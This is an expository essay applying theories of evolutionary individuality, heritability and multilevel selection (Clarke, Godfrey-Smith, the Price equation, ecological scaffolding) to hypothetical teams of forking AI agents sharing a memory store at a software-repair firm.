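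*Contextual organismality* raises another problem with the chart. A single point can't show how a group changes over time. The ten bug-fixers might share everything while the budget is ample but hold back useful notes when only eight of them can stay. Their place on the chart would then depend on when someone looked.

### Mechanisms that fix the level of selection

Clarke's own definition starts from the fact that bottlenecks and germ lines both limit selection among the parts of a body. Clarke calls anything that does this a policing mechanism, whether it makes the parts more alike, stops them from passing on their differences, or stops those differences from affecting reproduction. Other examples are worker bees preventing one another from reproducing and damaged cells destroying themselves.

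Policing alone does not make an individual. A human muscle cell has plenty of policing, and its parts work together with hardly any conflict, but it has lost its own capacity to take part in selection, so nobody needs to count muscle cells to understand human evolution. Clarke therefore adds a second requirement, demarcation, which covers any mechanism that increases or maintains selection between wholes. Sex does this by making offspring differ from one another, and a boundary does it by stopping wholes from mixing. Colonies of *Botryllus*, a sea squirt that spreads over rocks, have an immune reaction that can block fusion with a neighbouring colony, apparently to keep out cheats that would take more than their share of the offspring.

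For Clarke, an individual is anything that has both kinds of mechanism, to a greater or lesser degree. Allowing for degrees solves a puzzle about how individuals originate. Elaborate mechanisms such as germ lines look like products of selection between wholes, but such selection seems to need the mechanisms first. Clarke answers that the first step can be an accident. If a mutation makes free-living cells slightly sticky, they form clumps, and a little selection between clumps begins. Selection can then favour traits that hold the clumps together better, which strengthens selection between them, and the process repeats.

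The definition also suits agents because Clarke does not restrict heredity to genes. Aphids carry bacteria that affect how many young they produce, and mothers pass the bacteria on. Two aphids with the same genes can therefore differ in a way that selection can act on. Selection can likewise act on differences in memory between agents with identical weights, so identical weights do not show that selection among them has stopped.

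In the firm's teams, the live store acts as a policing mechanism, because a trick that one agent records is soon available to all ten. The access rules around the store act as a demarcation mechanism. If other teams could also write to it, the sharing that makes agents within a team alike would make the teams alike too, leaving the firm no differences between teams to select on. Whether one mechanism helps or hinders can therefore depend on another, and Sterner criticises Clarke for paying too little attention to such interactions.

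A further problem, especially for agents, is that most of the mechanisms are outside the team, because the firm decides which agents fork, which stores to copy and when a team ends. Clarke leaves open whether the mechanisms must be inside the team, and suggests that outside ones may be enough early in a transition if they are stable enough for their effect to be heritable. According to Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat is stricter and reserves full Darwinian individuality for collectives whose own members supply the mechanism, which makes them resilient when the environment changes. In his view, collectives that depend on outside scaffolding have only "Darwinian-like" individuality.

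### Information carried into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, take a different approach. They define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. The basic quantity is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next one:

*I*(*S*now ; *S*next) = *H*(*S*next) − *H*(*S*next | *S*now)

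*H* is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is an observer's uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty left after the observer sees the present state. The difference is how much the observer learns about the next state from seeing the present one.

Suppose that in an hour the team's store will be in one of eight equally likely states. That is three bits of uncertainty, since it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. If the present contents narrow the possibilities to two, one bit remains, and the store has carried two bits forward. If the client's latest request would settle which of the two it will be, the last bit comes from the environment, *E*:

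*I*(*S*now, *E*now ; *S*next) = *I*(*S*now ; *S*next) + *I*(*E*now ; *S*next | *S*now)

or 3 = 2 + 1. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how much the system depends on its environment and how much information it inherits.

The measure can also help find a boundary. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, explains that an observer can divide *n* variables into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways and see how well each system predicts itself. Four agents and a store, treated as five variables, can be divided in 30 ways. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* counts a subsystem as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. Such comparisons need a correction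 for size, because a bigger system has more states to predict and its raw score in bits never falls when it gains a variable.

Prediction does not require descent, so a high predictive score is not enough to show that something is an evolutionary individual. The hour hand of a clock has 12 positions, or about 3.6 bits of uncertainty, and knowing its present position removes all the uncertainty about its next one. A clock therefore scores perfectly even though it has no offspring. A memory store that nobody ever copies could score nearly as well.

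### Scoring four cases

The table applies the four standards to a siphonophore (such as *Nanomia*), an ant colony, a human and one of the firm's teams. An asterisk marks a score judged from the known facts. The other scores follow published assessments by Godfrey-Smith, Queller and Strassmann, Clarke or Carmel.

| Standard | Siphonophore | Ant colony | Human | Ten agents with a live store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
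| Godfrey-Smith: bottleneck | High* | Medium* | High | Low* |
| Godfrey-Smith: reproductive specialisation | High* | High | High | None* |
| Godfrey-Smith: integration | Fairly high* | Medium* | High | Low to medium* |
| Queller and Strassmann: cooperation and conflict | Much cooperation, little conflict | Much cooperation, some conflict | Much cooperation, little conflict | Much cooperation, conflict unknown* |
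| Clarke: policing | Strong* | Partial | Strong | Weak* |
| Clarke: demarcation | Strong* | Strong* | Strong | Weak, and supplied by the firm* |
| Krakauer and colleagues: self-prediction | High* | High* | High* | Medium* |

Some of these ratings are open to argument. Godfrey-Smith groups the man o' war with colonial animals and notes that its zooids are less tightly integrated than the cells inside each zooid, so a stricter judge would lower the siphonophore's integration to medium. An ant colony often has a narrow beginning, a single mated queen, but her daughters are not clones, so conflict is possible. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) lists disputes over the ratio of males to females, over queens, and over workers' sons.

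The agents have no bottleneck because the firm founds each new team from ten saved states and a full store. They have no reproductive specialisation because any of the ten could be the parent of next Friday's replacements. They seem to do better on cooperation than on anything else in their column, and under Queller and Strassmann's standard that could nearly be enough. Averaging the column would hide this disagreement, and it would also be wrong in principle, because under Clarke's definition no amount of policing makes up for a complete lack of demarcation.

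### Thinking as one without evolving as one

A group can be very good at acting together and still fail nearly every evolutionary test. Griesemer and Shavit point out that when a sports team wins a match, the win belongs to the team, and dividing it among the players makes little sense. But the team does not have descendants that inherit its style of play.

In a discussion of people who work closely with AI, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes evolutionary individuality from cognitive individuality. Evolutionary individuality is about which units selection acts on, while cognitive individuality is about whether the components jointly maintain and revise a common set of representations. Many biological collectives are units of selection but have no joint thoughts, and a system can become more integrated in its thinking without becoming a new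 unit of selection.

Shi gives four signs of cognitive integration, all of which come in degrees. Each component affects how the others process information. The components share a representation that outlasts the exchange that produced it. The system can use this representation for different purposes, such as memory, planning and communication. It can also revise the representation when it conflicts with something, and behave differently afterwards. Shi derives these signs from human language and memory, and describes the focus on representations as a theoretical choice, so the signs are a guide rather than an established test for software.

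Abrahamsson and colleagues studied four agents with arithmetic tasks, and the group showed some of the four signs. Each of the two linked agents supplied information that shaped the other's answer, and the store kept entries after they were written. Revision worked less well. When one agent overwrote another's entry, the second agent trusted its own record, and the group had no agreed version to correct. A better group that showed all four signs would still end with its task and leave no successor, so selection could not act on it.

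A collective outlook would not change this either. Douglas and colleagues imagine instances of one character that see themselves as a single intelligence and sacrifice some instances, as a hive does with its bees. An operator might produce this behaviour with one paragraph of instructions and remove it with another. In bees, the willingness to die for the hive is inherited, and it persists because colonies that have it produce more new colonies.

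### Carmel's test of human societies

Human societies are the best-known case of a group that seems to be turning into an organism. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tested this idea with a checklist that he and Shavit had earlier applied to the origins of multicellular organisms and insect colonies. The checklist covers the number of members, their specialisation, and their inseparability, meaning that members or small subgroups cannot survive and reproduce apart from the whole. Carmel tracked whichever society was largest at each point in the past 12,000 years and estimated specialisation by the number of occupations.

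| Society | Approximate size | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | Bands of 25–40, several to a tribe | 2–4 |
| Uruk, Mesopotamia, from about 5,800 years ago | 40,000 in the city at its peak | More than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt | 0.9 million about 5,100 years ago | More than 60 by about 3,900 years ago |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Today | More than a billion in China | Thousands; one US list has 5,412 |

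The largest society grew about ten-million-fold. Inseparability is harder to date because there are no records of early groups that broke away. Carmel reasons that a few hunter-gatherers had most of the skills they needed to start again elsewhere, whereas a few potters and clerks from Uruk did not. He treats inseparability as nearly complete from the first cities onwards. He hypothesizes that human society is undergoing an evolutionary transition in individuality through cultural and technological change.

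Carmel acknowledges that each item on the checklist could have other causes, and that people belong to several overlapping groups, whereas a cell belongs to one body. The most serious mismatch concerns reproduction. In the biological transitions that he and Shavit examined, the first specialisation was between members that reproduce and members that do not, and it appeared in groups of hundreds. Human societies have reached billions without it. Carmel replies that societies evolve by changing their members' behaviour, which doesn't require differences in who has children. He also predicts that as societies become more complex, they will control their members more, meet more of their members' basic needs and win more of the conflicts with them, and that the link between climate and population size will weaken.

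Part of the result is unsurprising because Carmel records each new high in size and leaves out the declines, so the series can only go up. More importantly, the checklist doesn't require societies to have offspring, which would make the test far too easy for agents. An operator can start 10,000 agents in an afternoon and give them 500 job titles, and they would seem to do well on two of the three items before doing any work. Only the third, inseparability, would take some effort.

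### The standard for agents

Clarke's definition is the best one for testing groups of agents. Under this definition, a collective of agents is an evolutionary individual to the extent that heritable differences in reproduction lie between collectives rather than between the agents inside them. It requires reproduction and selection, which clocks and sports teams lack, but not eggs, cells or genes. It also allows for degrees, which suits groups that may be only partway through a transition.

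A standard based on the capacity for selection is hard to apply, Sterner argues, because that capacity is hard to measure. Biologists struggle to measure fitness even in the laboratory, and they have no ready-made way to find out what a population would do under other conditions. Sterner therefore prefers to look for material features whose effects are already known. Godfrey-Smith's three scores are useful here as evidence about selection, not as requirements. Queller and Strassmann's chart provides similar evidence about conflict among the agents. Krakauer and colleagues' measure could help decide whether the memory store belongs inside the candidate's boundary, but not whether that candidate is an evolutionary individual. Agents are easier to study than aphids in one respect, because an operator can log every fork and every change to the store.

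Mechanisms outside the collective should count, as Clarke allows, but when a verdict depends on them, we should say who supplies them. If the firm stopped its Friday replacements and chose only between teams, its teams would immediately come closer to being individuals, even though no agent and no line of the store had changed. If the firm resumed the replacements, the teams would lose that status just as quickly.

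## Testing whether the collective reproduces and passes on its traits

Suppose the software-repair firm enlarges its first team from ten agents to forty over a year. The team's live store fills with notes on the client's code, and the team's score on a standard set of repair jobs rises from 40 points to 60. In December the firm wins a second client, copies the team's saved states and store, and sets the copy to work for that client. Only the December copying is reproduction. Adding agents is growth, and improving the store is persistence, as when an animal learns.

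We can tell these cases apart by counting the collectives before and after. The larger team and the better-informed team are each still one team, but after December there are two, and either can change or end without the other. If the firm moved the team to new servers and deleted the old copy, there would be one team again, so this is closer to relocation than to reproduction. A team of forty agents that splits into two teams of twenty has reproduced if each half takes its own copy of the store, but has only been reorganised if both halves keep writing to the same one.

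*Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes present AI systems as persisting without descent and compares their improvement to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they acquire during life. A system that keeps its improvements can get much better this way, but it leaves few alternatives to select among. If the firm has ten teams and closes the worst one every quarter, average performance rises, but after nine closures there is only one team left. The teams form a Darwinian population only if the firm fills each vacancy with a copy of a good team, which keeps the number at ten and lets new differences build on old ones.

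According to the same essay, there must be a parent–offspring map, a regular relation between each collective and those it founds, through which differences pass. Businesses usually lack one. The essay suggests that portable AI could change this if a business encoded its routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of deciding in a system that someone could copy into a new setting. The copy would recruit new people and produce a descendant business that resembled its parent. The idea is speculative, as the essay acknowledges, but it shows what the repair firm would need before the firm itself, and not only its teams, could be a candidate for an evolutionary individual.

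### Four ways to found a team

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that AI devices can reproduce solely through the transfer of algorithms from parent devices to the devices assigned to offspring. A team has more to pass on than a single device, and its operator can pass it on in several ways. Suppose the parent team has a planner, seven coders and two testers. Its shared memory holds 400 notes, one of them false, and its testers have developed a habit of rejecting any repair without a test.

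| How the new team starts | What it receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the whole store, with the roles | All 400 notes, including the false one, and who does what | Very little, if the agents' saved states come too |
| A summary of the store | The conclusions that the summary keeps | Rare fixes, reasons and perhaps the false note |
| One agent's saved state | That agent's context and habits | The other nine contexts, and notes it never read |
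| A mixture of several teams' stores | Notes from every parent | The combination that made each parent different |

Even a full copy of the memory store may not pass on all of the collective's traits. If nobody wrote down the testers' habit, it exists only in their context windows, and fresh agents reading the same 400 notes won't have it.

If the operator has the same model summarise every team's memory store, the model will probably keep the same sort of information each time, so the new teams will differ less than their parents did. A firm trying to breed better teams would then have less variation to select from.

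Starting a new team from one agent's state, by contrast, creates a bottleneck that makes the team uniform inside and distinct from other teams. But a coder's saved state may contain hardly anything about planning, whereas a siphonophore's egg carries what the colony needs to grow its different zooids. If the operator has to assign the roles again, the division of labour comes from the operator, and the parent team has passed on only part of itself.

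Mixing is the hardest to interpret, since a new team with five parents can't closely resemble all of them. The best evidence on mixing comes from attempts to breed microbes. Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, simulated 21 communities, each starting with four species drawn from a set of 15. In every round the communities grew, the seven that broke down toxins best became parents, and their offspring filled the next 21 tubes. After 50 rounds, the outcome depended heavily on how the new communities began:

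- **Sampling.** Each winner founded new communities from a diluted sample of its own cells. The score of the best community fell by 0.03 on average.
- **Pooling.** All the winners went into one pool, and every new community received a sample of it. The best score fell by 0.12.
- **Rebuilding.** The species of each winner were separated and put together again, ten cells of each, with a species added to or removed from a few communities. The best score rose by 0.22, and in 17 of 50 runs this method found the best of all 32,767 possible combinations.

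The median community improved under all three methods, but sampling and pooling soon made the communities so alike that selection had little variation to act on. Part of the advantage of rebuilding came from the exchange of species, because sampling also did better when Vessman and colleagues occasionally introduced new species, although pooling did not.

Unlike microbes, notes don't compete for food, so pooling stores need not drive any notes out. But an agent can read only so much at each step, so with a pooled store of 4,000 notes, every team may end up using the same popular few. For agents, rebuilding would mean keeping a standard planner, coder and tester on file and starting every team from a staff list. A serious weakness of rebuilding is that offspring resemble their parents because the experimenters put them together in the same proportions every time. When Vessman and colleagues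 stopped resetting the numbers of each species and let the best communities carry on for 25 more rounds, the score fell by 0.21, almost all of its earlier gain.

### Regressing offspring on parents

To find out how much a team inherited, we have to measure parent teams and their offspring, because knowing how the team began isn't enough. Breeders define heritability as the slope of the line that predicts the offspring's average trait from the parents' average trait, and the same calculation works for teams.

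An experimenter could score four parent teams on the standard repair jobs. Each parent would then found two new teams, one from a full copy of its store and one from a short summary of it, and the experimenter would score the offspring on the same jobs at the same age.

| Parent | Parent's score | Offspring from a full copy | Offspring from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 51 | 56 |
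| C | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| D | 70 | 68 | 56 |
| Mean | 55 | 55 | 55 |

To find the slope, multiply each parent's distance from the parents' mean by its offspring's distance from the offspring's mean, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the parents' squared distances:

slope = Σ(*p* − mean *p*)(*o* − mean *o*) / Σ(*p* − mean *p*)²

For full copies this is (210 + 20 + 25 + 195) / 500 = 0.9. For summaries it is (75 − 5 + 15 + 15) / 500 = 0.2.

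The slope predicts what selection will achieve:

response = slope × selection

If the firm lets only C and D have offspring, the parents average 65, 10 points above the mean. The next generation should then be 0.9 × 10 = 9 points above the old mean with full copies, but only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points above it with summaries. This matches the table, where the offspring of C and D average 64 with full copies and 57 with summaries. The firm selected equally strictly in both cases, but summarising lost most of the parents' advantage.

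Four teams are far too few for a real test, and each parent should have several offspring so that one lucky team doesn't decide the result. The test also needs a comparison group. If the developer releases a better model between generations, every new team might gain 15 points, and the firm could easily attribute the gain to its selection. Vessman and colleagues guarded against this sort of mistake by running the same procedures with parents chosen at random. The firm could do the same and count only the difference between the offspring of selected parents and the offspring of random ones.

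Which trait the firm measures also matters. Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018), in *Trait heritability in major transitions*, point out that collectives can adapt as collectives only if collective traits, such as a group's size, are heritable. But a collective trait may be heritable simply because it depends on a heritable trait of the group's members. In the models described in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, a collective trait was often more heritable than the cell trait it depended on.

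Averaging alone can make a team's score more heritable than a single agent's. Suppose inherited differences and luck contribute equally to the variance in single agents' scores, so that heritability is 0.5. In a team of ten forks with the same inherited ability, averaging the scores cuts the variance due to luck to a tenth. The heritability of the team's average is then 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, even if the agents never interact. The firm should therefore also measure traits that a lone agent cannot have, such as how the team divides its work or how often its testers send repairs back.

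High heritability doesn't require a long evolutionary history either. Snowflake yeast is a laboratory yeast whose daughter cells stay attached, forming branched clusters that break apart into new ones. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports measurements of parent and offspring clusters in strains taken from one experiment after 14 and 60 transfers. The broad-sense heritability of cluster size at reproduction, meaning the share of variation that inherited type accounts for, was 0.84. The averages for five traits in water fleas, which are undoubtedly individuals, were only 0.35 to 0.47. High heritability therefore shows that selection between collectives could work, but it is weak evidence of how far a transition has gone.

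### Likeness that is not inheritance

Teams that run on the same weights will resemble one another even if none is the parent of another. If every team scores between 54 and 56, each offspring scores close to its own parent and about as close to every other team's parent. The slope of offspring scores on parent scores may be zero in such a population, and resemblance alone doesn't give an operator any inherited differences to select.

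A shared operator is a worse problem because it can produce a steep slope even when parent teams pass nothing to their offspring. Suppose one manager gives teams plenty of computing time and they score about 70, while another gives little and they score about 40. If new teams stay with their parents' managers, high-scoring parents will have high-scoring offspring even if every new store is empty. Animal breeders address the same problem by having foster parents rear some of the young. The firm could assign new teams to managers at random, and give some of them an empty store or a store from an unrelated team. If those teams resemble the supposed parent as closely as teams that received its store do, the store carried no inheritance.

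Collectives can also become alike as they grow. Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020). Each new community started with 15 cells from a parent community, and in every generation the simulation removed the 200 communities furthest from an even, purple mixture. Mutations could change how fast the cells grew and how much they hindered cells of the other colour. In the early generations, red cells outgrew blue ones, so purple parents tended to have reddish offspring. By generation 9,000, almost any starting mixture grew into a purple community.

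Doulcier and colleagues call this the emergence of inheritance, because the offspring reliably restore their parents' colour and kept doing so for more than 200 generations after selection stopped. These communities would still do badly on the regression test, because a slightly reddish parent has purple offspring. The cells do inherit the traits that produce purple, and a lineage with different traits would settle on a different colour, but the slope shows inheritance only while the lineages still differ.

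Teams of agents could behave similarly. A new team with an empty memory store might arrive at its parent's division of labour within a day because the model's training leads every team to it, including teams with no parent. That division of labour would be reliable and useful, but the firm can select only traits that differ between teams and pass from parent to offspring.

### How a pond can make groups reproduce

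Clarke suggested that selection between groups could begin by accident, when a mutation makes cells stick together. It could also begin through ecological scaffolding, in which the environment initially causes the groups to reproduce.

Rainey illustrates this with a pond. Bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by attaching to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat gets too heavy, it collapses, and a cell from a surviving mat drifts over and starts a new one. Although no bacterium has any ability to form an organism, the gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, the drifting cells give mats offspring, and growth from one cell makes each new mat resemble the mat its founder left.

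*Individuality Through Ecology* describes the mathematical model that Black, Bourrat and Rainey built on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The environment consists of separate patches, each with a fixed amount of food. One cell founds each patch.
2. The cells divide and use up the food. Mutation occasionally makes a cell grow a little faster or slower.
3. When food runs short, deaths outnumber divisions and the population shrinks.
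4. At a fixed time, some force such as wind or water picks cells from all the patches at random and carries each one to a fresh patch. A patch with more living cells therefore founds more new patches.
5. The cycle starts again.

The outcome depends on when dispersal (step 4) happens. At the model's starting growth rate, a patch reaches its largest population after about 16.5 average cell lifetimes. If dispersal comes after 10 lifetimes, the patches are still growing and the fastest-growing cells leave the most descendants. If it comes after 30, fast-growing cells have eaten all their food and mostly died, while patches of slower cells still have many alive. Slow growth then evolves, even though fast cells would outcompete slow ones in any patch that held both. Founding each patch from a single cell protects the slow cells from that competition.

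In a further version, some cells can't disperse but help others to. With late dispersal, the cells evolved to produce these helpers in about 15 per cent of divisions. The group of cells in a patch is still only "Darwinian-like" in Bourrat's terms, not an organism, because the groups would stop reproducing without the patches and the wind.

Rainey also reports a laboratory version in which people, rather than the wind, move the cells. Sixty small wells held communities that looked yellow because they contained equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 communities and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into new wells. After 35 cycles of choosing at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community, whereas choosing the yellowest communities kept them yellow. At the start, offspring communities were unlikely to closely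 resemble their parents, so strong selection can maintain a trait even while inheritance is poor.

### What the operator supplies

A firm that runs teams of agents supplies the same conditions as the pond. Separate stores and access rules keep the teams apart, as the gaps between reeds do for the mats. The computing budget corresponds to the food, and the copy command to the drifting cell. But the firm also decides what counts as success, which nobody does in a pond, so its teams are more like the wells than the mats.

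The firm also decides when to found new teams, perhaps without realising how much the timing affects which traits are selected. Suppose agents can fork themselves until their team's weekly budget runs out, and the firm founds new teams from whichever agents are still running at its weekly review. A review on Monday afternoon would favour agents that fork as fast as possible, while a review on Friday would favour agents that leave enough of the budget to last until then.

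Traits that evolve under an ecological scaffold may not last once the scaffold is removed. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models cells that either divide or leave for a new patch. In the simplest case, each cell has a fixed chance of dividing, which evolves over generations to suit the current amount of food per patch. If the food supply returns to its earlier level, the trait evolves back too.

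The result was different when a cell's choice could depend on whether other cells were present. The best-coordinated cells divide when they are alone and leave when they are not, which wastes no food. Such coordination evolved in patches with 20 units of food but not in patches with 100, because partly coordinated cells did worse than uncoordinated ones in the larger patches. When Doulcier and colleagues restored the larger patches, coordination lasted if the cells were already past the partly coordinated stage, and often disappeared if they were not. So a temporary scaffold can have permanent effects, at least when the trait involves interaction and the scaffold stays in place long enough.

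This result is weaker than it may sound, because the patches remained and only their size changed. The firm could run an equivalent test by relaxing its budgets while still keeping the stores apart and copying teams. A harder test would be to stop issuing the copy command. Most of today's teams would fail it unless their agents had both the permissions and the inclination to set up another team with its own store.

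### Programs that came to reproduce as groups

Digital experiments have partly achieved group reproduction without such a command. In earlier work by Heather Goldsby and others, groups of self-copying programs lived in separate compartments. When a group had collected enough resources, the system cleared another compartment and placed one of the group's programs in it. The groups evolved, but the experimenters had written the rule by which the groups reproduced.

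Moreno and Ofria (2021) removed the compartments in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*. Their digital cells live on one grid, and each runs a program that can mutate. A cell that has collected enough resource can place a daughter on a neighbouring square, which destroys any cell already there. The parent can keep the daughter in its group or expel it to start a new one. No rule sets when a group reproduces, so a group's life cycle depends on many separate actions by its cells.

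Several life cycles evolved. In one, new groups repeatedly budded off and went on cooperating with their parents. In another, new groups formed at the edges of the parent group and then quickly replaced most or all of it. In a third, which Moreno and Ofria call "burst", new groups formed in the interior and replaced the parent from the inside out. To find out whether the burst cycle was useful or an accident, Moreno and Ofria disabled the instructions that produced new groups in the interior and had the altered strain compete with the original. The original won all 20 contests. It also won all 20 against a strain that could no longer regulate its genes and formed groups in the interior less often as a result.

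Some cells killed themselves. In two strains, suicide accounted for 2 and 15 per cent of deaths, and these strains won 18 and 20 of 20 contests against versions whose cells couldn't kill themselves. They also won at least 18 of 20 when the experimenters killed cells in those versions at random at a similar rate, so it mattered which cells died and when.

The system still had some built-in support for groups. Cells could recognise members of their own group from the start, and ageing groups lost the ability to grow and then to collect resource, which made room for new ones. In two of the four setups, medium-sized groups also collected resource faster. But cells shared more with their own group than with unrelated neighbours in all four setups, including the two where group size brought no such reward. Moreno and Ofria suggest that reliable kin recognition may be enough for some group-level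 cooperation to evolve. The contests show that the inherited life cycle affects a strain's success. However, nobody regressed the traits of offspring groups on those of their parents, so there is no parent-offspring slope for any group trait.

Le, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks*, gave the groups even less help. They simulated simple moving agents, each with a small neural network that steered it among its neighbours and away from predators. An agent with enough energy produced a mutated copy of itself, but the program had no rule for reproducing flocks. In the run they describe, the agents gathered into a single ring, which grew steadily from about step 2,000 to step 3,200 and then split in two. One of the new rings later also grew and split.

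Le and colleagues regard this repeated fission as a strong sign of a transition in individuality. But a raindrop that grows too large also breaks into smaller drops, and those drops inherit nothing that selection could use. The rings might look alike only because all the agents steer in similar ways, just as teams of agents look alike when they share weights. In the one comparison between a parent ring and its offspring, the parent's share of "soldiers", which can drive predators off, fell as it grew, while the offspring's share stayed steady, apparently because it met fewer predators. Le and colleagues leave measuring selection between groups to future work. A run with a few dozen rings, some with many soldiers and some with few, would be enough to test whether their offspring differ in the same way when they all face the same predators.

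## Measuring selection between collectives and within them

Selection can act on teams of agents once they reproduce and pass on their traits, but it may also act on the agents within each team. Under Clarke's definition, a team is an individual only to the extent that heritable differences in reproduction lie between teams. To measure that, we need to count success at both levels and work out how much of the selection happens at each.

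### Two ways to count a collective's success

Suppose the software-repair firm tries two kinds of team, each starting on Monday with ten agents. In a fast team, the agents fork freely and number 40 by Friday, but they have used up the week's budget and done little useful work, so the firm founds only one new team from them. A slow team has only 20 agents by Friday but has done better work, so the firm founds two new teams from it. Every new team starts with ten agents, and the old teams stop. The fast team did twice as well as the slow one if we count the agents it had by Friday, but half as well if we count the teams founded from it.

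Biologists use both counts, as Bourrat (2023) explains in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*. In multilevel selection 1, a collective's fitness (its reproductive success) is the number of new members it produces. In multilevel selection 2, its fitness is the number of new collectives it produces. The two counts often match. If a team of 10 agents produces 20 new agents and they form two teams of 10, the team has doubled by either count.

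The philosopher Samir Okasha used this distinction to divide an evolutionary transition into three stages. In the first, the parts merely cooperate, and the two counts are equal. In the second, collectives acquire their own life cycle, and the counts are proportional but no longer equal. In the third, the counts become independent, and Okasha holds that selection of the second kind has replaced selection of the first.

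By that standard, the firm's teams would seem to have completed a transition in their first week, just because the firm decides how many teams to found. *The role of the ecological scaffold* notes that the second kind of selection is often an artificial imposition, and it is here. A disagreement between the two counts is therefore poor evidence of a transition until we know its cause.

### The Price equation for two teams

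Counting members puts both levels in the same units, so a single equation can cover them. George Price published the basic equation in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. For collectives of equal size whose members pass on their traits unchanged, the two-level version is

mean *w* × Δ*z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*) within each collective]

The terms are:

- *z* is an agent's trait. In the example below it is 1 if the agent contributes useful notes and 0 if it doesn't.
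- *w* is the number of successors the agent leaves, meaning the agents in the next round that descend from it, including itself if it continues.
- *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* in one collective.
- Δ*z* is the change in the average trait across the whole population.
- Cov is covariance. To find it, multiply each item's distance from the average trait by its distance from the average success, then average the products. It is positive when items with more of the trait leave more successors.
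- E is the average over collectives.

The first term on the right measures selection between collectives, and the second measures selection within them.

Take two collectives, A and B, with ten agents each. Contributors write notes that help everyone in their collective, but writing takes time that they could have spent on jobs that earn them forks. Eight agents contribute in A and two in B. Each agent leaves 1 + 2*p* successors, where *p* is its collective's share of contributors, minus 0.5 if it contributes. (No agent can leave 2.1 successors, so these are averages.)

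| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors' share at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Successors per contributor | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Successors per non-contributor | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Successors of all contributors | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Successors of all agents | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Contributors' share afterwards | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Contributors lose ground in both collectives but gain ground overall, because A, where most agents contribute, now supplies 22 of the 35 agents. The Price equation shows how much each effect matters:

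1. **Mean success.** The 20 agents leave 35 successors, so mean *w* is 1.75.
2. **Between collectives.** A's share of contributors is 0.3 above the average, and its mean success of 2.2 is 0.45 above the average. B is equally far below on both. Each product is 0.3 × 0.45, so the term is 0.135.
3. **Within collectives.** Contributors leave 0.5 fewer successors than their teammates. The covariance in a collective is −0.5 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which comes to −0.08 in both A and B.
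4. **Total.** 0.135 − 0.08 = 0.055, and 0.055 / 1.75 = 0.031. This is the rise from 0.50 to 0.53.

Selection between the collectives is stronger here only because of how the contributors are distributed. Other distributions of the same ten contributors, with the same costs and benefits, give very different results.

| Contributors in A and B | Between | Within | Contributors' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
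| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.43 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.135 | −0.08 | 0.53 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.71 |

Mean success is 1.75 in every row. Contributors decline when the collectives are identical, because selection can then act only within them. They spread fast when the members of each collective are all alike, as they tend to be if a single agent founded it, because selection then has no differences within a collective to act on.

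The advantage in the middle row is also temporary. If A and B continue under the same rule, the contributors' share reaches 0.58 after three rounds, then drops below half by the sixth. By then nearly all the agents are in A, so there is little difference between collectives left to offset the contributors' losses inside A.

It also matters that A is allowed to outgrow B. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* makes a similar assumption in a model of contributors to a public good, where groups with higher payoffs grow at the expense of the others. If the firm instead cut both collectives back to ten agents after each round, without changing their shares of contributors, the overall share would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. A fixed headcount for every collective removes selection between collectives in the first sense.

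In the equation for the second way of counting, *W* is the number of new collectives, and the second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring collective, weighted by the number of offspring. Suppose the firm founds three new teams from A and one from B, each with its parent's final share of contributors. The two terms are 0.30 and −0.085. Dividing their sum by the mean number of offspring, which is two, gives a rise in the average share of about 0.11, from 0.50 to 0.61. The contributors' losses inside A and B are the same as before, but they now appear as differences between offspring teams and their parents. A firm that looked only at parent and offspring teams could therefore mistake competition among its agents for inaccurate copying.

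### When a difference between teams is not the team's doing

A positive between-collective term in the Price equation doesn't prove that belonging to a collective matters. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give the example of deer. If faster deer survive better, herds with a high average speed will do better than slow herds, even if each deer's survival depends only on its own speed. The equation would register selection between herds even if we divided the deer into herds by drawing arbitrary lines on a map.

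The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose eight agents in A and two in B know a faster search method, which gives each of them two successors instead of one, whichever team they are in. The between-collective term is 0.09, even though each agent would have had the same number of successors if the firm had shuffled the agents between teams.

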